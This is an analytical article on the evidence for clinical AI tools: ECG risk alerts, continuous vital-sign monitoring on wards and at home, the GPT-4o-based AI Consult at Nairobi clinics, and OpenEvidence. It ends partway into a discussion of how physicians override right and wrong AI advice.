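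Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). For patients with high-risk tracings, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90), and the cardiologist Topol reports an absolute reduction of 7 deaths per 100 in *When medical AI is lifesaving*. A 31% reduction equal to 7 deaths per 100 implies that about 23% of high-risk patients died without the alert and 16% with it. If a tenth of patients were high-risk, 7 fewer deaths per 100 of them would lower overall mortality by 0.7 percentage points, which matches the difference between the two groups.

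Physicians gave high-risk patients in the alert group more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues say that exactly how the alert reduced deaths still needs explaining. Cardiac deaths in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for less than a third of the 7-point drop in deaths. Most of the benefit, if it is real, must have come from preventing deaths from other causes. In the control group, a high-risk tracing also predicted death from sepsis and cancer.

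The trial compared the alert with no alert, so it can't show that the neural network was necessary. The network's score correlated with age, heart rate and an ordinary early warning score. Perhaps a message telling physicians to look again at a tenth of their patients would also have worked if a simpler method had picked the patients. The alert in the SCREEN sepsis trial used only a simple bedside rule, and it also reduced deaths.

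Public bodies and a hospital in Taiwan funded the work. Several investigators may profit if the algorithm is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals, because their institution has licensed it to Quanta Computer. The training code is public but the trained weights are not, so other hospitals need permission to test this exact network.

Nobody appears to have replicated the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 review, found no other randomised trial with a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. Other researchers have continued to study prediction. For example, Tsaban, Harari and colleagues (2026) trained a network on past Israeli records to predict death within a year (*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality*), but no physician received its predictions.

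The most similar recent trial had discouraging results, although it tested a different output. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) randomised hospital patients to an AI reading that checks for a weakly pumping heart. Physicians ordered an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, for 17.1% of patients with the AI reading and 17.3% without it. Mortality did not differ significantly either (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). These were secondary outcomes, but a reading that doesn't lead to more scans has little chance of helping patients through earlier diagnosis.

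### Responsibility for an output the physician cannot check

Suppose a man of 70 is recovering from a hip operation. He is eating breakfast, his blood pressure is normal and his tracing looks unremarkable, but his physician receives a text saying that he has a high risk of death. She examines him and finds nothing. If she moves him to intensive care anyway and a colleague asks why, she can only point to the message. Answering for a decision normally means giving reasons. One can argue that she has none of her own here, so the judgement is the software's and she can't fairly be held responsible for it. (Independent review also matters in American law, where it helps decide which software counts as a medical device.)

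Physicians routinely act on laboratory results they can't re-derive. A doctor who treats a potassium of 6.4 did not measure it and may have only a vague idea of how the analyser works, yet the result is a good reason for treatment. The laboratory is responsible for the measurement, but the physician still has to judge whether it fits the patient, whether to repeat it and what to do about it.

This reply shows that physicians don't need to be able to check every step behind an output if they have good grounds for trusting the instrument and some way of noticing when it has gone wrong. These conditions are much easier to meet for some AI readings than for others.

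| | Potassium of 6.4 | ECG suggests a weakly pumping heart | ECG suggests a high risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output describes | A substance in the blood now | The heart's pumping now | An event in the next 90 days |
| How to confirm it | Repeat the blood test | Echocardiogram | No test can confirm it |
| What to do if it is right | Lower the potassium | Treat heart failure or its cause | Look for a cause |

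An echocardiogram is a good check on an AI reading that suggests a weakly pumping heart. In the American EAGLE trial, described in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, primary care clinicians received an email after a positive reading suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram. If they neither ordered one nor explained why not, they got another email. They could not see the problem in the tracing, but the scan would show whether the network was right before anyone started treatment. The physician could take responsibility for the diagnosis because it rested on the scan.

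A predicted risk of death is harder to check than a laboratory result. A laboratory can test its analyser every morning with a sample whose potassium level is known. A hospital can compare predicted deaths with actual deaths, but only months later and across many patients, and by then the alerts may have changed who died. The physician also learns little from individual cases. If the man with the new hip is alive after 90 days, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the extra attention may have saved him.

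She also can't tell how much the warning adds to what she already knows. A potassium result gives her separate information about the patient, but the risk score partly reflects age and heart rate, which she has already taken into account, so she may count them twice. A falsely high potassium result also has known causes, such as red cells bursting in the tube, while she has no list of what causes the network's errors.

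A randomised trial can make up for some of this. Physicians may reasonably rely on a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that patients who take it live longer. Lin and colleagues' result similarly supports a policy that a physician who gets an alert should look at the patient again, and she can take responsibility for how carefully she does that. But the trial gives little support for any particular treatment, because it is only one trial and doesn't show which of the physicians' responses helped.

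A physician's ability to check the reading also depends on experience. When Queen of Hearts flags a tracing with no ST elevation, an experienced cardiologist may recognise a subtle pattern that a junior doctor in the emergency department can't see. A heatmap shows the junior doctor which part of the tracing led to the flag, but not why it matters. That doctor will find the reading almost as hard to check as a predicted risk of death, and the useful checks are a second tracing a few minutes later, a bedside ultrasound or a call to the cardiologist. The software is most valuable in these cases, since anyone trained to read an ECG can see an obvious STEMI without it.

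## Continuous monitoring with wearable sensors on wards and at home

A standard electrocardiogram covers about ten seconds, and someone usually reads it soon afterwards. A wearable sensor records a patient day and night, including hours when nobody is looking at the data.

On an ordinary ward, a nurse measures vital signs every four to six hours and may miss changes in between. Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, cite a study of surgical patients whose oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) sometimes stayed below 90% for an hour. Nurses who checked patients every four hours missed more than 90% of these episodes.

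WARD, a research project at two Copenhagen hospitals, tries to fill this gap. A chest patch measures heart rate and breathing, a finger oximeter measures oxygen saturation, and a cuff measures blood pressure every 30 to 60 minutes, so blood pressure is not monitored continuously. As with the London chest sensor, the readings go by radio to a server. Citeline's *AI powered patient alert system can save time and lives* describes how software on the server removes artefacts and sends an alert to an app on a nurse's smartphone if an abnormal value lasts long enough.

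### The cost of waiting

Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery. During the night her oxygen reading drops below 88% five times, for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 minutes, because she is sleeping deeply or lying on the sensor. At 3:10 a.m. it drops again, this time because her painkillers are suppressing her breathing, and it stays low. If the software sends one alert per episode, the required duration has these effects:

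| Time below 88% before an alert | Alerts that night | Alert for the dangerous drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 3:11 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 3:15 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 3:20 |

With the ten-minute rule, the nurse gets five fewer unnecessary alerts but learns of the real problem nine minutes later. WARD limits this delay by alerting sooner when the drop is deeper.

A simple ten-minute timer can also miss a long drop in oxygen, because it restarts when the reading briefly rises. If the reading is low for eight minutes, rises to 89% for one minute and falls again for eight, no alert goes out, although the patient's oxygen was low for 16 of the 17 minutes. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* describes another system that uses the median of the last five minutes instead, so a single stray reading can't trigger an alert or hide a long drop.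 The alert still comes a few minutes late.

Real patients are harder to classify than the woman in the example. *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery* (Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2026) covers up to three days of recordings from 277 patients who had no complications in the month after surgery. Each patient's longest spell with oxygen saturation below 88% lasted a median of 9 minutes, but it lasted at least 31 minutes for a quarter of them and at least 115 minutes for one in twenty. A rule that alerts staff after ten minutes below 88% would therefore flag almost half of these normally recovering patients at least once.

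The 323 patients who had complications also had a median longest spell of 9 minutes, with almost the same spread. No waiting time at this threshold would therefore separate the two groups well. This does not show that long drops are harmless, because some of the complications had little to do with oxygen.

### The Copenhagen results

Kjærgaard, Aasvang and colleagues applied WARD's filters to recordings from 716 ward patients with severe medical illness or major surgery. Removing artefacts reduced the median number of alerts per patient per day from 137 to 101, and adding duration rules reduced it to 19. With the same approach, Sigvardt and colleagues' patients at home, who were presumably less ill, had only 5 alerts a day.

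Even at 19 alerts per patient per day, a nurse looking after six such patients would get about 38 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 13 minutes. Two of the investigators founded the company that sells the system.

Khanna and colleagues credit the Danish system's results partly to artificial intelligence, and the trade press also calls it AI. But the FDA clearance documents describe "knowledge-based algorithms", which suggests fixed rules that a nurse can easily check rather than a trained model. According to Innolitics' *Retrospective analysis of vital sign data from 794 patients*, the evidence for clearance included a comparison of how many alerts different filters produced, though fewer alerts are useful only if the remaining ones identify the patients who need help.

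*Time to detection of serious adverse events* (2025) reports that among 505 WARD patients, the first severe deviation in a vital sign came a median of 42.8 hours before a serious adverse event, while clinicians first suspected the event only 13 minutes before it. This is weaker evidence for sending alerts than it seems, because patients who recover normally have deviations too. If nearly all patients' oxygen levels drop on the first night after surgery, nearly every patient who develops pneumonia on the third day will have had a deviation two days earlier, even if the two are unrelated. An earlier WARD study of surgical patients found no significant association between the total duration of abnormal vital signs and later serious events, although patients with a fast heart rate or low blood pressure had more serious events.

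The project's randomised trial is better evidence. All 400 surgical patients wore the sensors, but staff received alerts for only half of them. Khanna and colleagues report that patients in the alert group spent 47 fewer minutes a day with an oxygen saturation below 88%. The trial's registry entry, Rigshospitalet's *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs and Automated Alerts*, lists the primary aim as reducing the time patients spend with severely abnormal vital signs. With 400 patients, the trial was too small to detect a plausible fall in deaths.

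### Other ward trials

Khanna and colleagues ran a similar trial on two surgical wards at Wake Forest, a teaching hospital in North Carolina. Every patient wore a wrist monitor. Nurses on one ward could see the readings and receive alerts on their hospital phones, while the monitors on the other ward were covered and silent, and the wards swapped every four weeks. The software sent an alert when oxygen saturation fell below 90%, heart rate rose above 110 or mean blood pressure fell below 65.

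The 394 patients with covered monitors spent a median of 103.5 minutes of the first 48 hours with oxygen saturation below 90%, compared with 70.8 minutes for the 404 with visible monitors. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the reduction was 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%), smaller than the difference between the medians. The adjustment is questionable because it included transfer to intensive care and death in hospital, which the alerts might have affected. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

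| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Given new oxygen therapy | 55% | 54% |
| Rapid response call | 9% | 12% |
| Moved to intensive care | 5% | 8% |
| Died in hospital | 1% | 2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The investigators calculate that the trial would have had to be at least ten times as large to detect differences in such outcomes, and they concede that half an hour less with low oxygen may not matter to patients.

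Nurses gave extra oxygen equally often in both groups, so it is unclear how the alerts worked. Khanna and colleagues think the nurses responded more simply, by waking patients, changing their position or telling them to breathe deeply. The researchers had planned to record whether each alert led to no response, action by the nurse, or a call to a physician or an emergency team, but staff did not document their responses well enough. The trial therefore can't show how often physicians heard about alerts or what they decided.

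Other trials are less encouraging. In a pilot with 150 surgical patients, the investigators chose thresholds and delays that produced fewer than one alert per patient per day, and nurses were told about each one in person. Patients spent a median of 6.7 minutes with oxygen below 85% when nurses got the alerts and 4.6 minutes when they did not. The times varied so much between patients that the difference is not evidence of either harm or benefit.

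The trial in *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* measured new disability three months after surgery, an outcome that patients would care about. New disability affected 39.1% of monitored patients and 43.7% of the others. However, the pandemic ended the trial at 57% of its planned size, and all 230 monitored patients came from one hospital, so the investigators did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

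Continuous monitoring with alerts probably reduces the time some patients spend with low oxygen, but no trial has yet shown that it prevents deaths or serious complications on ordinary wards. Dong and Yang (2026) reached a similar view in *From perception to response*, a review of 32 studies. They found much stronger evidence that sensors detect abnormal vital signs than evidence about how staff responded.

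### Patients at home

In the Copenhagen and Wake Forest trials, the same staff cared for patients with and without alerts, so any difference came from letting the nurses see the data. Home monitoring trials usually give one group both the technology and a team to watch it, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Home monitoring has been tested longest in heart failure. When the heart pumps too weakly, fluid builds up in the body, and a patient may gain weight for days before becoming breathless. In *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*, a trial of 1,653 American patients, Chaudhry and colleagues (2010) asked one group to phone an automated system every day and report their symptoms and weight, which clinicians then reviewed. Within six months, 52.3% of this group had died or returned to hospital, compared with 51.5% of the group receiving usual care.

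A German trial by Koehler and colleagues (2018), *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure*, had a better result. Patients sent their weight, blood pressure, ECG and oxygen saturation daily. Software helped sort the readings, and physicians and nurses at a telemedical centre were available day and night to call the patient, change a drug or arrange admission. Over a year, about 8% of the 765 monitored patients died, compared with about 12% of the 773 others.

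A staffed centre may be necessary to reduce deaths, but it isn't enough if the patients are stable. Koehler's group had tested a similar service, also with physicians on duty around the clock, in an earlier trial of 710 patients, and it did not reduce deaths. The later trial enrolled only people who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year, who had more to gain. To isolate the effect of the software, a trial would have to give both groups the same centre and show the software's rankings and alerts to only one centre team.

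Wearable sensors send far more data than a daily weighing. Sigvardt and colleagues describe a trial in which monitoring 100 patients at home generated more than 60,000 alerts. About 95% were technical and resolved automatically, leaving some 3,000 for health professionals. In their own study, 14 patients had a serious adverse event within 30 days. For 11 of them, it happened more than a day after monitoring ended, because most patients wore the sensors for only about three days. University Hospital Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg plans to follow 3,095 people in hospital and at home with real-time alerts in a larger Danish study, *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs and Automated Alerts*.

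Diabetes clinics divide the work differently, leaving urgent alarms to the patient and reviewing the data later. A glucose sensor under the skin gives a reading every five minutes. American law treats such a stream differently from a single blood result when deciding which software is a medical device. If glucose falls dangerously low, the alarm sounds on the patient's phone, since the patient can eat some sugar at once. In a programme for children at Stanford, described by Prahalad and colleagues (2024), software ranks patients by how much they seem to need help, and diabetes educators review those at the top and send advice. The children's glucose control was better than that of earlier patients at the clinic, although the comparison was not randomised and the families also received more support.

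### Who is on duty at 3 a.m.

A hospital ward has a nurse on duty at all hours to receive alerts. At Wake Forest, an alert that the patient's own nurse did not answer went to other nurses on the floor and then to the unit manager. The US patient-safety agency AHRQ recommends sending each alert only to the clinician responsible for the patient, which reduces nuisance alarms but makes this kind of backup essential.

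A patient at home has no nurse on hand to answer alerts unless someone pays for one. In Sigvardt and colleagues' recordings, alerts peaked at about seven in the evening, when the day staff of an ordinary clinic have left. A cardiologist who agrees to receive a patient's readings on her phone can't be on duty every night, and if an alert arrives while she is asleep, nobody else knows that it needs an answer. The fault then lies with whoever set up the service without a rota, not with the cardiologist.

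Monitoring may still be useful if a hospital can staff it only during office hours, but the hospital has to tell patients when nobody is watching the data. Otherwise a man who wakes up breathless may wait for the hospital to call instead of phoning for an ambulance, and the monitoring will have made him less safe.

### Data that nobody looked at

Sensors collect far more data than any clinician could read. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* covers 1,529 ward patients and about 10 million minutes of recordings. A score combining their vital signs reached the alarm level in 51,842 of those minutes, or about six minutes per patient per day.

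After a patient dies, someone can find the hour in the stored data when his oxygen saturation was 84%. It will look as if the hospital knew and did nothing. One argument is that a hospital that chooses to collect data takes on a duty to watch them, because the patient reasonably assumes that the sensor on his chest is there for his benefit. The opposite argument is that he is no worse off than on a ward without sensors, where nobody would have recorded the drop.

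This problem arose directly in the Wake Forest trial, because the covered monitors recorded low oxygen levels that the nurses could not see. The review board allowed the trial without individual consent because every patient still received routine checks, a reason that resembles the second argument. But the investigators did not rely on it completely, and set the covered monitors to send an alert if oxygen fell below 80%, heart rate rose above 150 or systolic blood pressure fell below 70. Apparently they thought it acceptable for moderate abnormalities to go unseen, but not immediately dangerous ones.

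As a general rule, staff are not obliged to read every minute of a patient's sensor data, but the hospital must have a reliable way of alerting them to dangerous readings. If a filter suppresses an alert, the people who chose the filter are responsible, not the nurse who never received it. The physician's duty begins when she has a reason to look. If a nurse calls her at 4 a.m. because a patient is confused, and the oxygen trend for the night is on her phone, failing to open it is much like failing to read the latest blood result.

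Another option is to do without alarms and have staff review the data at fixed times. On the Dutch ward in *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, nurses reviewed the trends six times a day and doctors once. Staff know what to check and when, but a patient who deteriorates just after a review may wait about four hours for the next one.

### When the sensor is wrong

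All of these arrangements depend on the readings being roughly accurate. Filters can remove brief errors, such as those from a loose sensor, but not persistent ones.

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood absorbs each differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device converts the ratio into an oxygen saturation using measurements from volunteers. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and for many years most of the volunteers had light skin. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at about the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

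Suppose a patient with dark skin has a true saturation of 86%, but the oximeter reads three points too high and sends the software 89%. Under WARD's rules, a reading of 88% or less triggers an alert after ten minutes, but a reading of 89% has to last an hour. The software therefore alerts the nurse 50 minutes later than it would with an accurate reading, and anyone checking the alert log would find that it worked as designed. Raising the threshold for everyone would help this patient but produce many more false alerts for other patients.

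Comparing each patient with her own earlier readings partly solves the problem, since an error of three points cancels out if it stays the same. But the error often changes, because it can depend on blood flow to the finger and on the oxygen saturation itself. In January 2025, American regulators proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people and across a wider range of skin tones, but hospitals will keep using older devices for years.

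If a patient is breathless or confused and the phone shows 93%, the physician who gets the call can check the reading with an arterial blood sample, which will give the true saturation within minutes. But she has to know that the oximeter could be wrong, and a patient whose readings never trigger an alert may not come to her attention.

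## A language-model assistant in Nairobi clinics

AI Consult, which a chain of Kenyan clinics introduced in 2024, works from the notes a clinician types, whereas the software in the earlier cases works mainly from measurements such as blood results or oxygen readings. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, checks the notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes before the patient leaves.

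Penda Health, which runs the clinics, handles more than 1,000 visits a day in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a physician. Clinical officers train for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own, so they have the responsibility that physicians have in the other cases. The assistant's output appears on the computer where they write their notes, not on a phone.

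### From the note to a colour

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the system works during a visit. When the clinician finishes entering the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs and clicks elsewhere, the system sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model also receives Penda's instructions, which include a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of how serious a problem must be for each colour. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average.

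| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change or keep the entry. If she changes it, the model checks the new version. On Liu and Liu's scale this is advisory support, because the software can delay the clinician but can't order or cancel anything.

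WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. The team also had to relax the threshold for flagging gaps in the patient's history, because these gaps were triggering too many red alerts.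 Since late advice is of little use, the team chose a fast model over slower ones that might reason better.

Two reviews of the first version reached very different conclusions about its safety. Penda's own quality team looked at 100 cases and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, fewer than one in 3,000 random samples of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice, so the two teams probably judged harm differently. Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first draft had disappeared from the final version.

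### The 2025 study

From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the others, the model ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

To measure errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3) than those without it.

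The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the raters' standard, clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two raters scored the same visit, their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement makes the estimates less precise but shouldn't favour either group.

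Much of the improvement came after Penda began pushing its staff to act on the alerts. In February, when clinicians had received only initial training, treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. From March, respected colleagues coached the others, and Penda told clinicians how often they ended a visit with a red alert unresolved and how this compared with their colleagues. The share of such visits fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed technical problems in February that had slowed the responses.

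A clinician who leaves a red alert unresolved may have clicked it away unread rather than decided to override it. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The alerts did not yet appear reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after red alerts that the clinician could not see.

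Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of its employees are among the authors. Blinding the raters offers some protection against bias, but an independent test was still desirable.

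### The 2026 trial

That test began four days after the first study ended, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested version 2.0 of AI Consult, which again ran on GPT-4o, and they describe the tool in the 2025 study as "almost identical" to it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda.

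The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care elsewhere, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU reported this adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

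Such a reversal can happen when the two groups are distributed differently across clinics. Suppose that without the tool, treatment fails in 3% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool lowers these rates to 2.4% and 0.8%. If three quarters of the AI group attend the first clinic and three quarters of the control group attend the second, the overall failure rate is 2.0% with the tool and 1.5% without it. The trial had similar imbalances, with 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group at the Zimmerman clinic, but 90 and 585 at Pipeline. The adjustment is therefore reasonable, but a possible benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence that the tool helps.

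The notes showed a much clearer improvement. The same panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool (28% to 136%). The increase for treatment plans was almost the same.

### How both results can hold

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if the clinician makes a mistake. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Even if every treatment failure in the trial resulted from an error, 13% fewer errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial was large enough to detect a fall to 1%, but Bilal Mateen, one of its investigators, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

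Penda made no special effort to increase use of the tool during the trial. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and the panel thought their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably used AI Consult in the weeks before and may have learned from it to avoid common mistakes, which would make the two groups more alike.

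But the clinicians' notes improved a lot, which is odd if they often ignored the advice. The system let them copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may have rated some text that the model wrote. AI Consult may improve the record more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, treated malaria or diagnosed high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. With AI Consult, antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

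In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested feedback from a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving the model's feedback. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The main ratings covered 491 visits.

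The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and were very satisfied with the feedback. Academic physicians who had only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infection, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

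This working paper tested a different tool on staff with more basic training, who knew their plans would not affect treatment, so its results may not apply to Penda. But they show a weakness in both Kenyan studies. Someone reviewing the notes can tell whether a diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the clinician missed a symptom or recorded it wrongly. The language model has the same limitation. It can sometimes prompt a new examination, as it did for the boy with the heart defect, but only if something in the record looks wrong.

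AI Consult probably prevents some mistakes, though fewer than the ratings suggest, and most of those mistakes would not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks.

### Apps that physicians question themselves

OpenEvidence, an American search service, provides answers only when a physician types a question on her phone or computer. The answers are in prose, with references to journals and guidelines. Unless a hospital connects the service to its records, it has only the patient data she provides. If she asks how to treat pneumonia and forgets to mention that the patient's kidneys are failing, the answer may be correct in general but dangerous for this patient. In March 2026, the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York announced that they would make OpenEvidence available inside the electronic record, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

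TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a *JAMA* study of 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and 14% concerned diagnosis. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. The company claims to reach 65% of American physicians, but nobody has independently confirmed this figure.

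Physicians often used the service for questions outside their own field. About 70% of surgeons' questions, for example, were not about surgery. Physicians most need help with such questions, but they are also least likely to notice a wrong answer to them.

OpenEvidence's results in independent tests have been less impressive than its growth in users. Exame reports a *Nature Medicine* comparison from June 2026 in which three general-purpose models outperformed both OpenEvidence and its competitor UpToDate Expert AI on medical knowledge, agreement with clinical criteria, and 100 real questions from physicians. Twelve professionals reviewed the answers to the physicians' questions. A letter in the same journal in September argued that the tests were too limited for such broad conclusions. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that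 OpenEvidence announced new models that month, one of which scored 100% on a set of medical exam questions. The June results may be out of date, but a perfect exam score doesn't show whether the answers help patients.

There is little evidence about actual decisions. Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, mentions a Mayo Clinic study of five cases where OpenEvidence had little effect on treatment decisions. He also notes that the company earns money from advertising and has withdrawn from the European Union and the United Kingdom.

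A service that responds only when asked doesn't interrupt anyone with false alarms, but it helps only physicians who already have a doubt. Njeri thought the boy had a cold, so had no reason to ask about his heart. Penda abandoned its own on-request version partly for this reason. OpenEvidence and the AI company Anthropic are now offering a free version of OpenEvidence in about 100 low- and middle-income countries, according to Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ valued at $15 billion*. Clinicians there may likewise not use it when they need it most.

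Another advantage of AI Consult is that the clinician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's feedback, so she has to form her own view first. With OpenEvidence, a physician can enter the patient's symptoms and get a list of diagnoses before she has thought of any.

### Checking a sentence and checking a score

A physician who doubts a risk score usually can't tell which part of the calculation went wrong, because the score is a single number, but she can check each part of a written reason. Suppose a model advises an antibiotic for pneumonia because a boy's breathing rate of 44 a minute is too fast for his age. The clinician can count his breaths again and look up the limit, which the World Health Organization sets at 50 a minute for babies of 2 to 11 months and 40 for children aged one to four. The model's sentence would read equally well for a two-year-old, for whom the advice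 is right, and for an eight-month-old, for whom it is wrong.

A score also has an advantage over prose, because a hospital can compare the predicted risks with what later happened to its patients. The colours are the closest thing AI Consult has to a score. Korom and colleagues compared them with physicians' ratings and reported how often the physician raters found an error after each final colour.

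| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The colour was informative for diagnosis and treatment but useless for the choice of tests, where errors were about equally common after all three colours. Physicians found errors in one in three treatment plans even when the tick was green, so a clinician who takes green as approval is relying on the software too much.

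The reason given with a colour may not explain it either. The model generates both as text and can produce a plausible reason for a wrong warning. References help only if the physician opens them, and she still has to decide whether the patients in the study resemble hers.

Checking advice in this way seems difficult in practice. The Nigerian health workers knew the model could be wrong and had instructions to adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Physicians have more knowledge, and laboratory-style experiments have tested how much that knowledge helps them.

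## Experiments on how physicians use right and wrong AI advice

A physician with the final say can correct the software's mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the physician corrects 50 of the wrong ones but also overrides 45 of the 900 right ones.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Errors after her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
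| 100 wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 right outputs | 855 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 95 |

Her checking reduces the errors from 100 to 95. She is ten times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one, yet she barely helps, because right outputs are nine times as common. If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, r the share of wrong outputs she rejects and f the share of right outputs she rejects, the share of errors that remain is:

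w(1 − r) + (1 − w)f

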